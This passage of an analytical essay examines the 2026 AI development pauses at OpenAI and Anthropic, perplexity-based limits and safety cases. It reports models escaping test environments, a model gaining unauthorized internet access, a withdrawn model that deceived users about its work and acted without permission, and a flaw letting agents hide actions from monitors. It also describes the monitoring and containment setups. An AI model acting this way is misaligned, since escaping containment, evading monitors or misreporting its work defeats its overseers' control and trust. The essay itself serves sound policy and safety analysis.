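A more serious problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki himself acknowledges, in Mint's *Explained*, that step-by-step reasoning makes models drastically more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If companies had agreed in 2023 to stop just below GPT-4's score, the limit would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from then until late 2025. A workable limit therefore needs the "other measurements" that Pachocki mentions but does not specify.

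Companies could also cheat by deliberately making their models' perplexity worse. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a company could do this easily, with only a trivial loss of the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that this would be easy, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game. Stein-Perlman also objects that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit was in place, so models could improve suddenly once it ended. He would rather cap computing power or require a delay before companies deploy new models.

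Others view perplexity more favourably. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a natural measure to track and to use for limits in many schemes for pacing AI. One of her colleagues thinks it is much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic, Google and the other developers to publish their scores too. Even if outsiders can at first compare only models from the same company, he argues, that would show whether progress was speeding up.

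### What the November proposals leave open

Neither proposal gives a number for the first limit. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear in the range from 0.68 to 0.70, but he has not proposed that range as the limit. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters reported that he had not specified the monitoring milestone, how it would be measured or who would verify it. OpenAI's later statement focuses the first condition on monitorability but sets no minimum level for it.

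Without a standard for when it is safe to resume, a temporary limit could become permanent. Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. A company that joined the agreement would be promising to stop for an unknown time, which is the kind of promise Anthropic withdrew in February. It would lose less by keeping the promise because its rivals would have stopped too, but only if they all stayed in the agreement.

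OpenAI has not said what would happen to a company that crossed the limit. Altman suggests that discussions about perplexity could build on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary accord under which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards. The Vanguard USA found no mention in Pachocki's essay or TechCrunch's report of any other developer agreeing to his proposal. Without enforcement, a company determined to keep racing could stay outside the agreement, or join it and continue in secret.

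## What did the pauses of 2026 show?

While OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for common limits on AI development, they also stopped some of their own work. Some pauses began roughly as a responsible scaling policy intends, when there were signs of a dangerous capability and the safeguards were late. Others followed incidents in which a model did something its developer had not authorised. OpenAI also cancelled one release because the model behaved badly in tests.

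| Pause | What set it off | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Incident in July | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, from August 7 | Finding that Astra might be Critical | Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Varied by project |
| OpenAI, largest planned run | The incident and the Astra finding | One reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
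| Anthropic, summer | Followed a series of incidents in the industry | Riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Incident | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests | Release | Cancelled |
| Anthropic, next model | Decision to raise its standards | Pretraining | At least six weeks, from November to January |
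| Anthropic, new frontier models | Misuse filters not good enough for more capable models | General release | Until the filters improve |

### OpenAI's August pause

In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On August 18, OpenAI explained its next steps in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then checked each project before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and delayed its largest planned run for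 longer.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the July incident, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development, as its Preparedness Framework required. Some of Astra's training and testing already met the new requirements and continued. On August 18, a significant number of projects were still waiting.

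The framework calls for a halt to development at the Critical level, but OpenAI only slowed Astra. This may have satisfied the rule, since the company was specifying the required controls at the same time. Outsiders can hardly tell, because the framework had left the security standard for Critical vague and OpenAI wrote it during the pause.

OpenAI first said it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and took 25 days to confirm that it had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Astra scored 100 percent on a public benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built another test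 from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tried Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found and exploited unknown flaws. On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model.

Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial almost eight months after its first session, and it gave no clear answer about biological risk. A cyber test can give a clear answer much sooner because testers can let a model attack real software in isolation. By the time OpenAI confirmed the tentative finding from August, it also believed Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, so only the tentative finding had slowed the work.

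OpenAI used the time to isolate research projects from the internet and from its other networks, so that a single breach would not let a model out. It also extended its monitoring, which had covered internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning but not every run in which a model used tools. The new system covers everything Astra does with tools, as well as all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Detectors that need little compute check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that need more. If staff get a top-priority alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, a narrower rule for individual runs that adds to its rule for pausing whole models.

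OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the only figure it gives is for monitoring, which adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If that power comes from a fixed supply, OpenAI can do only 83 percent (1/1.2) as much of the monitored work. Over a year, that is like losing two months of the work, more than four times the length of the two-week pause, so the permanent safeguard may set research back more than the pause did.

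OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28, after putting the new safety and security requirements in place. Before the restart, it used smaller runs to check how its models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. On September 1, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

### The September pause and the cancelled release

About three weeks after the large run restarted, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited, unauthorized access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, and this time also stopped most internal use of them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that this pause ended on October 1. OpenAI later complained that the pause had hurt it competitively but gave no figure.

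During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and ways to reach the internet, which the company fixed before it resumed. It also improved its systems for monitoring models and shutting them down. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes the new approach as building an "offline world" for training and testing. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

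OpenAI had also tested its research environments in August, and a model still got out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had examined OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found other weaknesses, including a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on October 22.

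In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models in that month's pause. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and did not always tell users honestly what it had done. She said it was also worse about continuing tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

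These faults concern how a model tends to behave, so a policy based only on capabilities would not catch them. OpenAI set no date or condition for releasing this version. It hopes to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model, so it gave up a release but kept the pretrained model. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. That makes the case weaker evidence that OpenAI made a sacrifice, since customers also dislike a model that misreports its work.

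### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic had trouble over the summer too. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) notes that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped internal test environments. At the end of August, Anthropic reported that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. This is somewhat at odds with its statement to Axios less than two weeks earlier that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

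Amodei announced a delay on November 30, and press reports differed on what it affected. Johnson reported six more weeks before release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) covered both release and training, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay to training only.

Amodei's essay describes the pretraining delay and the release pause separately, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* correctly treats them as two measures. According to the paragraph in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". The essay also says that Anthropic had recently stopped the general release of new frontier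 models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were not yet good enough for more capable models. In addition, Anthropic had limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

The release pause is close to what METR had in mind in 2023, because the company held back a more capable model when a safeguard was late. The pretraining delay is different. Anthropic decided that its alignment and security weren't good enough for the next generation of models, and wanted time to improve both. Amodei says no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay.

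Anthropic had already indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Nolan reports that it is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The company is also setting up new computing systems to protect its weights, and will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. In January, Anthropic will extend the pretraining delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

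Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would be about half its lead. He gives no estimate of lost revenue.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had been listed for only 11 days, opened about 7 percent higher after the announcement and closed up 15.9 percent at $106.45. The delay may not have caused the rise. Rumours had circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and the share price was already volatile. According to Scripps News, the company's value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and then fell to around $1.3 trillion. Still, the reaction is some evidence that investors do not always punish a company for slowing down.

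A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the delay is real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. In that case, Anthropic would lose very little by pausing. Another commenter replies that a fake pause would be such an egregious deception that somebody inside would expose it. Anthropic now has outside evaluators with "employee-like access" who might be able to check, but for now Amodei's statement is the main evidence that the delay is real.

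### Did safeguards arrive faster during the pauses?

OpenAI wrote new security rules, moved projects into safer environments and greatly extended its monitoring within weeks, while Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards took 20 months. OpenAI may have been faster partly because it lifted the restrictions one project at a time. A research team could resume its project only once it was in an environment that met the new rules, so researchers had as much reason as the security team to finish the work.

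The comparison with ASL-3 makes the pause look better than it should, because OpenAI already had much of what it needed. For example, its safeguards for GPT-5.6 included detectors that read a model's internal activity, and it later used such detectors to monitor Astra's training.

OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the pause probably explains only part of this. In a test based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went after forbidden targets 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to several long-running projects, including changes to pretraining, which a two-week pause in reinforcement learning could hardly have produced. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. After the July incident, OpenAI strengthened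 Astra's training to refuse such requests, so the delay may have helped more here.

Nobody knows how fast OpenAI would have worked if it had kept training. Public embarrassment gives a company's managers a strong reason to hurry, whether or not they pause training. Separating the effect of the pause from that of the embarrassment would require a similar company that had a similar incident, kept training and published how long its repairs took. No such comparison exists. The evidence covers a handful of cases at two companies over about five months, and the companies supplied nearly all of it.

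### Could the companies have built them earlier?

OpenAI could have avoided at least part of its August pause. Based on retrospective tests, it believes the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the July incident, but it was not using them in the test where the models escaped. In the earlier formula, *s* was close to zero for customers and much larger for OpenAI's own researchers. Developers often test models with safeguards off, so they need strong isolation and monitoring around those tests. OpenAI could have extended its monitoring to them sooner.

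Other weaknesses were harder to foresee. OpenAI set its strongest models to look for flaws, and one they found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the fault in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. The discovery supports Bostrom's argument that some safety work goes much faster once a powerful system exists. OpenAI allowed for this in August by moving safety and alignment projects into the secure environments first.

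Anthropic's delay looks more avoidable. The Frontier Safety Roadmap it published earlier in the year already covered the two things it wanted to improve, alignment and the security of its model weights. By October 19, it had postponed and then broadly achieved the first phase of its most ambitious security work, and had retired its only dated alignment goal. Six weeks later, it announced that it was delaying its next model to work on security and alignment. If Anthropic expected to need better alignment by November, it had a good reason to keep a deadline for it, though it might have needed the delay anyway because the retired goal covered only some of its alignment work.

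The misuse filters show that early preparation can fall short, because each new generation of models can force developers to start again. Anthropic had been working on the filters for years and published a much cheaper version in January 2026, but by November they were not good enough for its newest models.

### Did rivals gain?

OpenAI and Anthropic did not pause together. When OpenAI announced its August pause, all the leading developers had signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, but Axios reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi thought Anthropic had a clear edge with Opus 5.5. He suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by holding back its next top models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released a major upgrade or another developer caught up. Anthropic did pause general releases later in the autumn, though it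 gave its misuse filters as the reason.

The advantage that thezvi described came mainly from the models the two companies already had and from one that OpenAI chose not to release. The September pause was only days old, so it cannot have been the main cause. Neither company has published figures on customers or revenue lost because of a pause.

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its leading models for a total of 25 days in its two pauses, and Anthropic plans to delay pretraining for at least 42. The totals are only roughly comparable, because these are different activities and OpenAI held its largest run back for longer. If the delays set each company back by about the same amount, they would leave the gap between the two nearly unchanged, much as a joint pause would. But neither company could count on this when it stopped. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control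 Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but did not itself announce this until October 23, so a rival relying on public statements could have thought for three weeks that it was still paused.

### Pausing without a promise

In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but it still paused some of its work in the summer and again in the autumn. The halt clause in OpenAI's framework applied only after a capability finding, so it did not require the company to stop reinforcement learning after the July incident or to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said in a later policy statement that it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard if continuing would pose an unacceptable risk.

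This is good evidence that a company can stop for weeks without a binding pledge. It doesn't show that a company would stop for years, which is what Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old policy might require. The companies also decided for themselves what to stop and when they had done enough to restart. OpenAI's response to the Astra finding is the one clear case in which a written capability rule called for a slowdown, and the company kept working on Astra wherever it thought the new controls were good enough.

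In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a full pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks that small would require many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. If he is right, six weeks of better security work is useful but far too short to achieve this.

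Amodei still supports the threat of a pause. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers laws that block the training or deployment of new models without matching safeguards over laws that limit computing power for research, because the threat of being blocked encourages companies to build safer technology. Anthropic made the same argument for its own policy in 2023. Amodei now wants the government to make that threat to every company.

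### Deciding before the training run

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a particular training run or release is acceptably safe. OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases on September 29, while its most capable models were still on hold. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, where models can learn to cheat because cheating earns rewards. A policy based on capability thresholds lets a run continue until a test finds a danger, whereas a safety case requirement means the developer must show that its safeguards are adequate before the run starts.

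When a developer can't tell whether its model is dangerous, a threshold rule may let it carry on, whereas having to make a safety case gives it a reason to wait. OpenAI had already done something similar in August, when it held back its largest run until it had more evidence from smaller ones.

The earlier decision can mean a longer delay. In the running example, the safeguards need nine more months and the model will become dangerous in six. Suppose the training run that makes it dangerous starts in month four. Under a threshold rule, the developer trains until month six and pauses for three months. If it needs a safety case for the whole run before starting, it waits five months, from month four to month nine. In return, the developer has no dangerous model that anyone could steal or misuse before adequate safeguards are ready.

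OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what they ask of developers:

- Clean the training data and penalise cheating, so that the model does not earn rewards for it.
- Track whether the model recognises that it is in a test, and set levels at which this blocks the run.
- Keep the model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from the automated graders, so that training does not teach it to disguise its thoughts.
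- Use partly trained versions of the model to attack the systems that contain it.
- Keep records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- Set up alerts that can pause a run automatically before it causes harm.

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Each new level of AI capability brings new complexity, so a developer has to argue in advance that a model is safe when it can only forecast the model's abilities. The attacks with partly trained versions help because they let the developer update its argument during the training run. OpenAI also judges its own safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, says the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review such decisions and a board committee may oversee them.

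The September guidelines did not cover internal or external deployment. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI needs these later checks even if its safety cases are good. It reported no way in which GPT-6.1 Astra was more dangerous than it had expected, but it found through testing that the model was less honest than its predecessor.
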